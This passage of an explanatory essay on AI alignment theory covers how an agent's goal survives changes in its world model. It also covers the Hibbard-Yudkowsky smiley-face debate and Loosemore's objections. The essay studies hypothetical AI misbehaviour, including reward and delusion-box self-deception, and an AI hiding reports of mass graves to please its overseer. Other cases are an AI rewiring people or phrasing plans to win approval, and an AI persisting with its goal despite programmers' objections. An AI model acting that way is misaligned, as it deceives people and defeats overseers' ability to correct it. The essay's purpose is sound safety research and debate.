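Yudkowsky compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. The ordinary concept of a person treats minds as wholes. Once people learn that minds have parts, they find that some animals have some of the parts, such as a smaller frontal cortex, but lack others, such as language with nested clauses. Even if everyone agreed on the facts about chimpanzee brains, redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would still include or exclude chimpanzees, so whoever rewrote the definition would be deciding how much chimpanzees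 matter. He concludes that rebinding is partly a decision about values and may require any consideration that bears on them.

He suggests separating the parts of the problem. One could first assume that carbon-12 is the only isotope of carbon, which removes the awkward cases, and ask how the goal should be translated from "atom of type 6" to "nucleus with six protons". A second task would be to build an agent that recognises awkward cases and asks people about them.

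### Keeping what one cared about

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes that if something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should by default value that other thing in the same way. His example is an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the outside world to be warm and wouldn't be satisfied with only feeling warm.

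Scientists then show that heat is the disordered motion of particles. When members of this species picture particles bouncing about, they feel no warmth, and some conclude in despair that heat never existed. But the bathwater still contains heat, which they now know is particle motion. Yudkowsky thinks they have confused the fact that the universe contains no heat beyond moving particles with the value judgement that such a universe is therefore cold and worthless. He sees no reason to accept that judgement.

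This default is less helpful when people have built a theory on top of what they value. Suppose the species had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had decided that caloric was what mattered. After the discovery, they could look for the closest thing to caloric in the new physics, which might be electricity. Yudkowsky thinks it makes more sense for them to go back to their original feelings about warmth and attach those to the motion of particles. The diamond agent could make a similar mistake if it searched quantum physics for the nearest thing to its old indivisible atoms. It might choose electrons, which are indivisible but aren't carbon.

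He doesn't settle which theories to rescue and which to discard. Many explicit moral theories are incoherent or cruel, which is a reason to go back to the feelings underneath them. But some of the best ones grew partly out of factual mistakes. The belief that God created souls equal helped produce opposition to slavery, and a procedure that discarded everything with such an origin might discard the idea that all thinking beings have rights.

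Yudkowsky also admits that consistency doesn't require any of this. A creature that had stopped caring about warmth would be consistent, and so would one that had transferred its feelings to moving particles. He offers the default as an appeal to people who are still confused and have to decide which kind of creature to become. AIXI-atomic isn't confused, because its utility function already fixes what it cares about, so the argument gives its designers a reason to build something else but gives AIXI-atomic no reason to change.

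### Water, gold and jade

Philosophers of language faced a related question about words. On an older view, a word such as "gold" applies to whatever fits a description speakers have in mind, like "a heavy yellow metal that doesn't rust". If so, a large enough change in the description would change what the word applies to, and scientists who thought they were learning more about gold would have started talking about something else.

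Saul Kripke, in lectures from 1970 published as *Naming and Necessity*, argued that "gold" refers to whatever is the same kind of stuff as the samples people originally called gold. Iron pyrite looks much like gold but isn't the same stuff, so the word doesn't refer to it. People could even discover that gold had never really been yellow. When chemists found that gold is the element with atomic number 79, they learned what the word had referred to all along.

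Hilary Putnam made a similar case in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. In 1750 nobody could have told the two liquids apart, and an Earth speaker and a Twin Earth speaker might have had exactly the same thoughts about them. Putnam held that "water" on Earth already referred only to H₂O, because that was the liquid Earth speakers had around them.

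This fits the common-sense response to the discovery of nuclei. It also suggests that designers should tie the goal to a sample. An agent told to make more of whatever this stone is would still have the stone after a revolution in physics, even if its definition of diamond had become completely obsolete.

The agent would then need a rule for what counts as the same stuff as the sample, which is the problem Petersen raises about the sample paperclip. Putnam held that two samples are the same liquid if they share their important physical properties, and that which properties are important depends on people's interests. This rarely causes trouble for water, because one hidden structure explains nearly everything people notice about it.

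Jade was a harder case, and Putnam mentions it himself. In the nineteenth century, chemists established that the stone people called jade was two different minerals. Nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron, while jadeite contains sodium and aluminium. People kept calling both jade. They could have reserved the word for nephrite, which Chinese craftsmen had carved for thousands of years, and treated jadeite as a lookalike, like fool's gold. The chemistry did not require either choice.

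Yudkowsky describes a similar case on Arbital, in which an imaginary species valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single thing. By default the species would keep valuing both, but learning how different they are might change how it felt about one of them. People can tolerate this ambiguity because they aren't trying to maximize whatever a word refers to. An agent maximizing jade would produce whichever of the two minerals called jade was easier to make, and if its designers had meant the other one, almost none of its output would be what they wanted.

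A sample also has features people may not notice. About one carbon atom in a hundred in a natural diamond is carbon-13, which has one more neutron than ordinary carbon-12, while any carbon-14 the diamond once contained has long since decayed. An agent that looked for the same substance as the sample might accept carbon-13, reject carbon-14, or insist on the exact mixture.

### Do people manage it?

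De Blanc ends by recommending that someone study how people carry their own values over to a new picture of the world. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), a LessWrong post, gives a discouraging answer. Dai starts with a robot that collects spare change around the house. Its utility function takes a list of everyday objects as input, so when a prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics, the function gets the wrong type of input and the robot crashes.

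Dai thinks that people face a similar problem and haven't solved it either. People's everyday models divide the world into oneself, other people and dumb matter. In those models, a person's pain is something like a label attached to that person, and selfishness only requires treating the thing labelled "self" differently from everything else. An AI whose model contained only particles would need a detailed physical description of itself before it could be selfish.

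According to Dai, people respond to new physics by keeping their everyday model and values unchanged and adding rules for when to consult the physics. A nurse can use an accurate model of nerve cells to choose a painkiller without deciding which pattern of particles is pain. Dai calls this clever because it puts off a problem that nobody can solve. He doubts that it would work in a future where people exist as thousands of copies, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries, because the everyday categories would no longer pick out anything definite.

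The usual example of a person who has come through such a change is a believer who loses faith in God, and LessWrong's *ontological crisis* entry presents this as a clear case. Dai disagrees, arguing that the person's new picture of the world is close to the old one because it still contains self, other people and matter, with the number of gods set to zero. Moving from either picture to a world of particles is a much bigger step.

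Dai then asks whether a good translation exists at all. Many people dislike arbitrary moral rules, so they would want a principled translation, but evolution put the human world model together piecemeal, and there may be no principled translation to find. In that case nihilism might be a reasonable response, and he thinks people dismiss it too quickly. One reader replied under *Ontological Crisis in Humans* that the problem seems to have too many solutions, since any number of translations would keep a change-collecting robot collecting change. The corridor example supports this, because the third cell could be translated to the new third cell, the new fourth, or a mixture of both, and each would give a usable goal. The difficulty is choosing among them, so Dai's worry about arbitrariness still applies.

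### Scoring the model instead of the picture

Later formal work took several routes, and some of it addresses a different problem from de Blanc's. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard, whose earlier proposal prompted the smiley-face story, wanted agents that wouldn't fool themselves. He was responding to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had argued that many kinds of agent would choose to use a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent change what it observes. Such a box could, for example, show the agent pictures of diamonds on a hijacked webcam.

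Hibbard bases his answer on his own experience. When his dogs are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and cares whether they are happy. He judges this by his mental model of the house, not by what he can see, so a film about happy dogs wouldn't satisfy him. He therefore defines an agent's utility in two steps. The agent first finds the single program that best explains its history of actions and observations, weighing the program's fit against its length. It then works out the probabilities of the program's internal states and calculates utility from those states.

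His example is a tiny world with three on-off variables, two of which the agent can see. Its utility is 1 whenever its action matches the third. The two visible variables normally run through a sequence of seven combinations, which two variables alone couldn't produce, so the agent infers that a third exists. One variable also flips at random 1% of the time. If the agent keeps watching, it can work out the hidden variable at every step. If it uses the delusion box to replace its observations with made-up ones, its information goes out of date and the accuracy of its guesses falls towards 50%. It therefore leaves the box alone without having to be forbidden to use it.

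Hibbard admits that this is an example, not a general proof. In a world without chance, an agent that had already learned the correct model would gain nothing from further observation, so it would lose this reason to keep observing.

The approach would help the diamond agent only if the agent could find diamond in its model. Hibbard separates worlds that designers know completely, such as chess, from worlds they know nothing about, where he thinks no goal over a model is possible. In the physical world, which is in between, the designers supply specifications, such as a person's name, photograph and address, and the agent has to match them to structures in the model it learns. Hibbard assumes that the agent has algorithms for this matching, which is the hard part of the diamond problem, and doesn't discuss how they work. If a specification matches nothing, he says, the agent may fail or may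 keep learning to try to find a match.

Hibbard's design does avoid one absurd result from the diamond example. Because the agent uses only its most probable model, a one-in-a-billion chance that the universe is made of classical atoms couldn't determine its actions. The agent's goal would lose its referent, and the agent might stop working, which is safer than moving its arm in odd patterns.

### Ghosts, and people one will never meet

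Unlike de Blanc's agent, which has to translate its own old goal, an AI that helps a person has to translate someone else's. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why this is difficult. People mostly care about *latent variables*, the parts of their world model that they infer and never observe directly. For example, people see only signs of another person's happiness, but they want the happiness itself. Someone can care whether a person who disappeared ten years ago has had a good life, even though they will never get any evidence of it.

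Wentworth defines the problem as finding which things in the world, or in another world model, correspond to a model's latent variables, and saying what "correspond" means. He assumes an idealised person who reasons by probability, maximizes expected utility, and models the world as causes and effects. She works out only the parts of the model she needs, so her utility function can include strangers she never thinks about. An AI would still have trouble helping her. Her choices don't reveal how much she values strangers' happiness, because nothing she does affects them. If the AI asks her to rank pictures of possible futures, it may learn that she dislikes seeing mass graves in the news, and then arrange for nobody to report the graves.

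A more basic difficulty is that the concept may refer to nothing. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If an AI helping her reasons with her world model, it will make bad predictions. If it uses its own better model, her utility function has no meaning, because that model has no variable for ghosts. This is a harder case of a lost referent than warmth, because heat turned out to be something else, while ghosts turned out not to exist. What the AI should do then probably depends on the person. One believer might want the family to go on leaving out food on the day of the dead, while another would lose all interest on learning the truth. No method for matching a believer's world model to the AI's could distinguish these two people.

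Wentworth thinks that some concepts correspond to something in the world. Trees are a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and learning about one tree helps to predict others, so an alien with a very different world model could notice the same pattern. The same should be true of diamonds. *The Pointers Problem* describes what a solution would have to do, but it offers no method for finding these correspondences, so it doesn't supply the diamond agent's goal.

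### When a concept is sure to survive

Five years later, Wentworth and David Lorell gave a partial answer in *Natural Latents*. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each agent has a latent variable that fully explains what the two parts have in common. This property is called *mediation*. For example, two chips from the same stone resemble each other because of the stone they came from, so someone who knew exactly what the stone was could learn nothing more about one chip by examining the other.

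The other condition they need is *redundancy*. A variable is redundant if either part alone determines it. The temperature of a gas in a sealed box at least approximately meets both conditions. Measuring any modest portion of the gas gives the temperature of the whole, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one portion provides almost no information about the motion in another.

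The main result is that Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, exactly when hers meets both conditions. Redundancy is enough because Bob's variable explains everything the two parts share. Either part determines Alice's variable, so the information in it is shared, and Bob's variable must contain it. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use one part of the world as his variable. Knowing the whole of one part trivially explains what it has in common with the other. Alice's variable then has to be computable from that part alone, and by the same argument from the other part, which is what redundancy means.

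The result also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was in the majority, and then does it again. The two majorities nearly always match, except when the coin is close to fair. Knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

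The most encouraging formal result for the diamond agent applies if the old model had a reliable test for diamond that worked on any chip of a stone. Any new theory that fully explains what the chips have in common must then contain enough information to determine whether the stone is diamond, even if the theory never mentions atoms. A designer could recover the answer by using the new theory to predict what a chip would look like and then applying the old test to that prediction.

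However, the guarantee holds only if the old and new theories agree about the two parts of the world, but agents often change theories because the old one made wrong predictions. A carbon-14 chip, for example, would set off a Geiger counter in a way that the old theory didn't predict. A variable that can be worked out from either part is also only as trustworthy as the parts. If the parts are webcam images instead of chips of stone, someone who can fake the images can make the variable indicate diamond when there is none. The test for diamond is redundant, but it also may not explain everything the chips share. Two chips of one stone may share a yellow tint from traces of nitrogen, so the concept that meets both conditions is likely to be narrower than "diamond" and closer to "stone of this exact composition".

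### Building the translation into the hypotheses

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, has taken an approach in which the designers write one fixed, coarse model of the world that contains the things the goal is about. Every detailed hypothesis the agent may consider comes with a map from its states to those of the coarse model, and the utility of a detailed state is the utility of the coarse state it maps to. De Blanc used the same composition, but he had to search for his map after the agent had changed its mind, while here each hypothesis has one from the start.

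The coarse model has to be loose enough to fit worlds that its designers haven't imagined. Kosoy uses *infra-Bayesian* theory for this. An ordinary model gives one probability distribution for what happens next, while an infra-Bayesian model gives a set of them, so the agent can plan for the worst one. A coarse model of this kind might specify that diamonds are hard and persist without specifying anything about what they are made of.

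This would give the diamond agent a goal that survives new physics, if someone writes a coarse model that is true of our universe and contains diamond. If the universe doesn't fit the model, the agent will be restricted to false hypotheses, as AIXI-atomic was. Some hypotheses would also predict exactly the same observations but have different maps, so that one counts a stone of carbon-14 as diamond and another doesn't. No experiment could show the agent which is right, so its choice would depend on how much weight it gave each at the start. Kosoy leaves open how well an agent can learn when hypotheses differ only in ways it can't observe.

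*Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which Kosoy introduced in 2021, uses a utility function that refers only to the computations a universe is running, not to physical objects. Its hypotheses cover both the physical state of the universe and the results of mathematical computations, and the theory has a rule for working out which of those computations are running. Defining the utility function this way removes much of the need for rebinding, because a program that adds two numbers is the same program whether its computer is made of classical atoms or quantum fields.

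Stating a goal in terms of which computations run is natural for goals about minds, if one thinks of a mind as something a brain computes, although Kosoy has said it is unclear whether the theory is a reasonable description of people. The theory also has trouble expressing a preference that some computation *not* run, such as one that amounts to suffering. It suits diamonds even less, because a designer would have to choose a program whose running counts as diamond, perhaps one that tracks the positions of bonded carbon atoms. A computer simulating those atoms would then satisfy the goal as well as a real stone.

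## Why would a happiness goal end in tiny smiling faces?

Hibbard published his proposal in 2001 as *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column in a computer-graphics periodical. He thought that rules for robots, like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, were hopelessly ambiguous, and wanted to give machines good motives instead. Engineers would hard-wire a powerful machine to recognise happiness. The machine would then learn to predict people's future happiness, much as investors' programs predict share prices, and use those predictions as its values, a motive Hibbard called love.

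Yudkowsky objected in May 2003 on SL4, a mailing list for futurists. He wrote that a drug that made everyone euphoric would satisfy such a goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Here too, the AI would seem to work until it was strong enough to win a fight.

Hibbard (2003) answered the next day that no intelligent machine would behave like this, because an intelligent mind builds a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. That model would connect happiness with family, food, shelter, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. His example was a baby, who at first loves its mother for touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As the baby learns more about her, these simple values grow into a rich set. Hibbard added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought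 of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

People's attachments do seem to grow in this way, but learning more about the world doesn't always cause this. A waiter who cares only about tips may learn all about his regulars' families, allergies and moods, and still care only about tips. Something about human babies turns a liking for milk into love for a person. Hibbard expected the same change in any truly intelligent AI, but he didn't explain what would cause it.

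### The draft chapter

The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky asked several mailing lists to check his chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was editing (Yudkowsky, *Two draft papers*, 2006). One chapter used Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure. If a superintelligence had this kind of recognition hard-wired, Yudkowsky asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

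Hibbard (2006) complained that the chapter went straight from his idea to a story about a failed army neural network, a method he had never proposed. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do, so tiny smiley faces would not fool them. He also asked Yudkowsky to discuss his newer work, because in 2004 he had replaced hard-wired recognition with recognition that keeps learning.

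In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), a public answer to the chapter, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason". He argued that the story contradicts itself because it needs an AI that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a human one. Even simple neural networks can learn the difference, he wrote, and face-recognition systems were already identifying individuals in surveillance video.

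Yudkowsky didn't think the AI had to be stupid. Yudkowsky (2006) argued that people judge an outcome stupid by how far it is from what they themselves wanted. A designer may imagine the AI inspecting its own recognition code, seeing that the code does the wrong thing and handing it back. But the AI is that code, and has no separate judgement with which to reject it. (Whether an AI that understands its designers' intentions would act on them is a further question.)

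### Telling things apart and sorting them

In a longer reply, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could distinguish a molecular smiley face from a smiling person. Even a trivial program can tell two pictures apart by checking whether their files are identical. But sorting pictures into smiles and non-smiles is a different task, because nothing in a picture marks it as one or the other. A librarian can likewise tell any two books apart, but can't work out from the books alone whether a comic-strip memoir belongs with the comics or the biographies.

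In Yudkowsky's illustration, which he used again in 2008 in *Magical Categories*, an AI learns from eleven labelled examples, three smiles and eight things that aren't smiles. After it becomes a superintelligence, it encounters eleven new things without labels. The table compares two rules it might have learned.

| | Label in training | The rule its designers want | Another rule |
|---|---|---|---|
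| Three human smiles | Smile | Smile | Smile |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| **Met later** | | | |
| One human smile | None | Smile | Smile |
| Two frowns, two cats, two galaxies and two nanofactories | None | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| Two molecular smiley faces | None | Not a smile | Smile |

Both rules fit all eleven training examples, and so does each of the 2¹¹ (2,048) ways of sorting the eleven new things. The designers want one particular sorting because of preferences they used to label the examples but didn't include in the data. The rule the AI adopts depends on how it learns.

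Hibbard was right that a network can learn to reject tiny smiley faces if its trainers include some among the examples, but the trainers would then have to think of every other borderline case. *Magical Categories* mentions a realistic miniature sculpture of a face, and a tiny artificial agent whose happiness counter is set to a googolplex, a number with more digits than the universe has atoms. Even people don't classify such things consistently. Someone sorting paintings might think the Mona Lisa was obviously smiling, although she is only paint.

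Some borderline cases don't exist until technology creates them. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. An AI could study any number of pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece without learning whether ending her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was in her condition, so the people labelling the pictures would have had no reason to consider cases like hers.

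Yudkowsky thinks people miss this problem for two reasons. When someone uses a concept such as "smile" to describe what a good machine should produce, its meaning depends on many of that person's values. Most of these never come up in ordinary use, so the concept seems simpler than it is. People also expect other minds to find the same things absurd that they do. Hibbard would never count a molecular face as a smile when describing what he wanted, so he thought no intelligent machine would either.

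### Counting the concepts

Yudkowsky supports the argument by counting possible concepts. For example, a black-and-white picture of two pixels by two has four pixels, so there are 2⁴, or 16, possible pictures. A concept of "smile" classifies each picture as a smile or a non-smile, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible concepts.

Suppose the trainers label three of the pictures. Each label rules out half of the remaining concepts, which leaves 8,192. For each of the other thirteen pictures, 4,096 of these concepts count it as a smile and 4,096 don't. The labels have ruled out seven-eighths of the concepts but give no information about the unlabelled pictures.

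A picture of 256 pixels by 256 has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures, a number with 19,729 digits. The number of possible concepts is 2 raised to that power:

2^(2^65,536)

Three hundred labels would leave only one concept in 2³⁰⁰, or about one in 2 × 10⁹⁰. That may sound like nearly enough to settle the matter, but the number of remaining concepts is

2^(2^65,536 − 300)

Subtracting 300 changes only one of the exponent's 19,729 digits. The labels show whether each of 300 pictures fits the concept, but half of the remaining concepts still include any other given picture, and half exclude it. Without some other way to choose among those concepts, a learner would need a label for every possible picture.

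Real learners also choose between concepts by *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some concepts to others whatever the examples. A learner that considers only a thousand concepts may need as few as ten well-chosen labels to settle on one, but the designer's concept has to be among the thousand.

The count therefore proves that examples fit more than one concept, but not that a learner will probably choose a bad one. That would follow only if the learner picked at random among all the concepts that fit, and no useful learner does.

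### The army's tank detector

The failed army network in Yudkowsky's draft comes from a well-known story, which *Magical Categories* tells at length. Researchers wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. They trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and kept another 100 photographs for testing. The network classified all 100 correctly, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance on new pictures. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

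Yudkowsky meant the story to illustrate that success in training gives no statistical guarantee of success on later cases from even slightly different conditions. It also illustrates how strong a learner's bias is. A network that chose at random among the concepts that fit its training photographs would have had one chance in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, of classifying all the test photographs correctly. The network had learned a real pattern, but not the one its makers intended, and their test couldn't reveal this because the test photographs had the same flaw as the training photographs.

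One reader of *Magical Categories* suggested that a learner should prefer the simplest concept that fits the examples. That would probably have made things worse in the tank story, because a program can measure the weather by adding up pixel brightness but has to recognise shapes to find a tank. Yudkowsky had also pointed out that researchers who wanted to detect the weather might have used the same photographs with a slightly different algorithm and been dismayed to get a tank detector.

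Yudkowsky warned that he had never found the story's source and that it might not be true, and it probably isn't. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to the early 1990s, and they differ in nearly every detail. The tanks appear in sunshine in some and under cloud in others. In other versions, the network learned the angle of the shadows, because the photographer photographed the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch, or it learned a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. *Detecting Tanks* adds that some of the earliest accounts already call the story a legend, and that nobody who worked on the project has ever come forward.

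The story of the tank detector that learned the weather most likely comes from a real project. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built a system to find tanks in aerial photographs for the US Army. It worked well enough that the army classified the final reports. Their preparatory research included a processing step that removed a picture's overall brightness, so the system was unlikely to have learned the weather. The story probably began when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked a speculative question about this kind of research at a conference in the 1960s.

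Some examples are better attested than the tank story. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, recalled in 2011 that a friend in Italy had trained a simple network to distinguish Bach's chorales from those of music students. Looking through the scores, Minsky noticed that the two groups had different notes in one corner of the page, and his friend confirmed that the network was using them. In another often-repeated case, a network identified wolves by the snow behind them, but its makers had trained it badly on purpose to test whether people would notice. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that biased data is a real problem but that the tank story exaggerates it.

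### Learning to agree with people

Hibbard had already changed his design by the time the draft appeared. In his 2004 version, one set of learning processes would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and be rewarded when the people it currently recognised agreed with it. Another set would learn how to act, and be rewarded when people were happy by the first set's criteria. Both sets use *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to do more of whatever earns a reward.

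Hibbard (2006) explicitly withdrew the hard-wiring and asked Yudkowsky for a fairer test, using a superintelligence that recognised people's emotions as accurately as any human and kept relearning how to do it. It would also model what made each person happy in the long term, and would count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people. Yudkowsky dismissed these changes as rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic.

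Hibbard's (2006) reply to the two-dataset argument was stronger. He pointed out that people rely on each other's classifications all the time, and agree well enough to understand one another. If an AI is rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications, a sufficiently intelligent AI will learn to classify as they do. It can't match everyone on ambiguous cases, but people agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face is not a human being.

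On this reply, eleven labels aren't enough, so people keep labelling to supply the missing information. This also answers the tank story, since training would continue in the conditions where the machine was working. Yudkowsky objected that the design only replaces one learning problem with another, because the AI now has to learn what counts as agreement, and it might fill the galaxy with molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

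He also argued that corrections would come too late. A weak AI can't make molecular faces, so its trainers can't correct that mistake while it is still weak. Once it can make them, its trainers' frowns count for little against trillions of tiny smiles. This argument is more convincing for a machine that learns only from what it has already done. A machine that described its plans could ask people about molecular faces before making any.

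A later commenter on *Magical Categories* similarly suggested giving a classifier a third category for things unlike anything in its training, and referring those cases to a person. The commenter also saw that this might fail, because a machine can't flag a difference it can't represent, just as a colour-blind person can't sort by colour. A classifier given only cropped pictures of faces, with no record of their size, might not flag a microscope image of a tiny, lifelike sculpture as unusual.

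### Do intelligent minds share concepts?

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that intelligence depends on forming reliable deep abstractions. He agreed that maximizing smiles was the wrong goal, and that a machine with that goal might turn the world into happy faces. But he wrote that a superintelligence is "not that stupid" and would not confuse smiling faces with happy people.

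Yudkowsky replied that a thing can belong to several deep abstractions. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and a good that people trade, so a label attached to an apple doesn't show which of these the labeller meant. He added that if the AI did distinguish smiles from happiness, that would count against Hibbard's proposal, because the AI would keep pursuing the smiles its training had rewarded.

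Legg thought the tank detector failed because it learned from scratch on a few photographs with an obvious flaw. He thought a superintelligence would learn from vast amounts of information from many sources. It would form good concepts of happiness, wisdom and kindness, even though people can't define them, because those concepts reflect real patterns that help predict the world. He suspected it wouldn't be very hard for its makers to then open up its "brain", find those concepts and make them its goals.

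Yudkowsky agreed that some categories help any mind predict things, but thought that the boundaries people need for decisions can fall elsewhere. He compared these decision categories to the category of poisons, which share no obvious physical feature and are united by their effect on the complicated human body. People can still find out which substances are poisonous by testing whether they kill, but there is no comparable test for what is right. An AI could learn to predict when people will say yes, but people also say yes to cocaine and to arguments whose flaws they haven't noticed. To predict accurately, the AI has to count drugs and bad arguments among the things that produce a yes.

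Legg and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different concepts. Legg's argument is strongest for concepts like "smile" and "person", which help to predict so much that a capable learner would probably form them. "Diamond" is another good candidate. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for concepts like "right" or "what people would want if they understood the situation", where people disagree and no experiment settles the matter. Happiness is somewhere in between. Hardly anyone thinks a molecular smiley face is happy, but people do argue about whether the man with a wire in his brain is.

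A learner with good concepts can still settle on the wrong one. Suppose trainers label 1,000 photographs as happy or unhappy, and mislabel 20 people who are miserable but smiling politely. The concept "happy person" fits 980 of the labels, while "person the trainers would call happy" fits all 1,000. If the learner's reward depends only on matching the labels, it gets more reward by using the second concept, and more training of the same kind gives it no reason to change.

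In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), a published email exchange, Muehlhauser and Hibbard returned to whether machines could learn what people value. Hibbard pointed out that linguists had spent generations writing down the rules of language, but programs built on those rules worked poorly, while programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real language did better. He expected the same to be true of values, which people can't write down accurately either. The success with language is some evidence that a machine can learn human categories that nobody can define, but it is easier to check whether a machine uses words as people do than whether it has learned what they would want in situations nobody has met.

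### The error Hibbard admitted

In September 2012, Hibbard wrote in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* that his proposal had been wrong, but not for the reason Yudkowsky gave. By then he had stated the goal as people's "long-term life satisfaction". The error, he wrote, was that the AI would learn to recognise this accurately and then change people to make them easier to satisfy. He called this an example of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Hutter and Daniel Dewey had already identified. Since he had admitted the real error, he considered the smiley-face argument "now moot".

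Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, had already raised a version of this with Hibbard in 2006, telling him that the AI would simply find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) replied that most people wouldn't recognise this as long-term life satisfaction, which includes love, meaningful work and good conversation. His reply answers Powell's case, but not one where the AI alters people so that a little dull work and an occasional chat really do leave them satisfied with their lives. That would be an unwanted instance, in the terms used for the earlier cases.

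His 2004 design might also have changed what counted as happiness. The AI was to learn what happiness was from the agreement of the people it currently recognised. Once it had altered those people, it would learn from their new answers, and they might well agree that they were happier than ever.

Hibbard was right that the argument no longer mattered for a proposal he had abandoned, but it also applies to anyone who trains a machine on labelled examples. They rely on the machine's inductive bias to handle cases the examples don't cover. Researchers can't tell from the count or the tank story how a particular machine will handle those cases, so they have to study the machine itself.

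## If a machine understands what was meant, does the problem go away?

Like Hibbard, the mathematician and AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought that an AI able to fill the galaxy with molecular faces would also know that nobody wanted them. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) turned this reply into a general argument against such stories and gave them mocking names. He called Yudkowsky's AI the Smiley Tiling Berserker. The Maverick Nanny came from a magazine article by Gary Marcus, who had suggested that a computer told to maximize human pleasure might put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system.

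Loosemore thought these stories gave the machine two incompatible properties. It is intelligent enough to be unstoppable, yet it believes that benevolence might involve forcing something on people violently against their will. Most people would question the sanity of a person who proposed rewiring everyone's brain so that they were happiest sitting in bottles, and Loosemore saw no reason to call a machine superintelligent for proposing the same thing.

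### A machine that knows it makes mistakes

Loosemore blamed an assumption he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, under which the AI acts on its conclusions despite its programmers' protests because it can't consider that its own reasoning went wrong. But a superintelligence would know that its concepts have vague edges, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it sometimes has to cut a search short. It would know it was fallible but act as though it weren't, and Loosemore didn't believe any intelligent system could tolerate that contradiction. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, he added that a machine this stubborn about the drip would have been stubborn throughout its development and would never have become superintelligent.

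He was right that a machine unable to revise its beliefs would be bad at most things. But the stories don't need such a machine. According to one reply, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, Yudkowsky's AI understands the protests and learns that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. It continues because its goal doesn't depend on whether they approve of the goal.

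Suppose an AI that maximizes pleasure is 95% sure that the drip would give each person 100 units of pleasure, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it would give none. Leaving people alone would give each person 10. The drip has an expected value of 95, so the AI chooses it. When the programmers object that they never wanted this, the AI learns something about the programmers, but the expected values stay at 95 and 10 unless it also learns something about how much pleasure the drip produces. It would drop the plan if somebody showed that the drip made people miserable, because it knows that it can be wrong about facts, but the programmers are objecting to its goal.

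A commenter on Loosemore's longer version made the same point. The programmers write code that they call "benevolence", but it calculates some quantity B001, while people use the word to mean a different quantity, B002. A superintelligence would discover the difference but have no reason to switch, because switching would produce less B001. Loosemore answered that he had used "benevolence" in its ordinary sense and that the commenter was only repeating the standard story. But in the ordinary sense, the drip is evidence only that the plan scores well on B001, not that the AI believes anything about benevolence.

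Loosemore had a better argument about *checking code*, a part of the program that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had agreed that a check like this was an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking first.

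The question exposes a real gap in Yudkowsky's example, since an AI that follows a rule to ask first isn't rewarded for satisfied answers. But a designer would have to write the rule to cover everything that could influence the answer. An AI could get permission by describing the drip as "a universal programme of mood support", without touching anyone's brain. Whether that counts as asking depends on where the boundary of the concept lies, much like whether a molecular face counts as a smile.

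Loosemore also thought the stories assumed the wrong kind of machine, which he called a Canonical Logical AI. Its symbols have fixed meanings, and it has explicitly stated goals and a utility function. He preferred "swarm relaxation", in which many small units with no clear individual meaning adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints. The system's motives are spread through the same process. He wrote that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, whereas about seven billion people were general intelligences of the other kind.

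In this respect he anticipated later AI better than many of his opponents did, since large language models are closer to his swarms than to logical machines with a list of goals. But the seven billion people he uses as examples do little to guarantee safety, because they include swindlers who understand exactly what their victims want.

### The genie knows, but doesn't care

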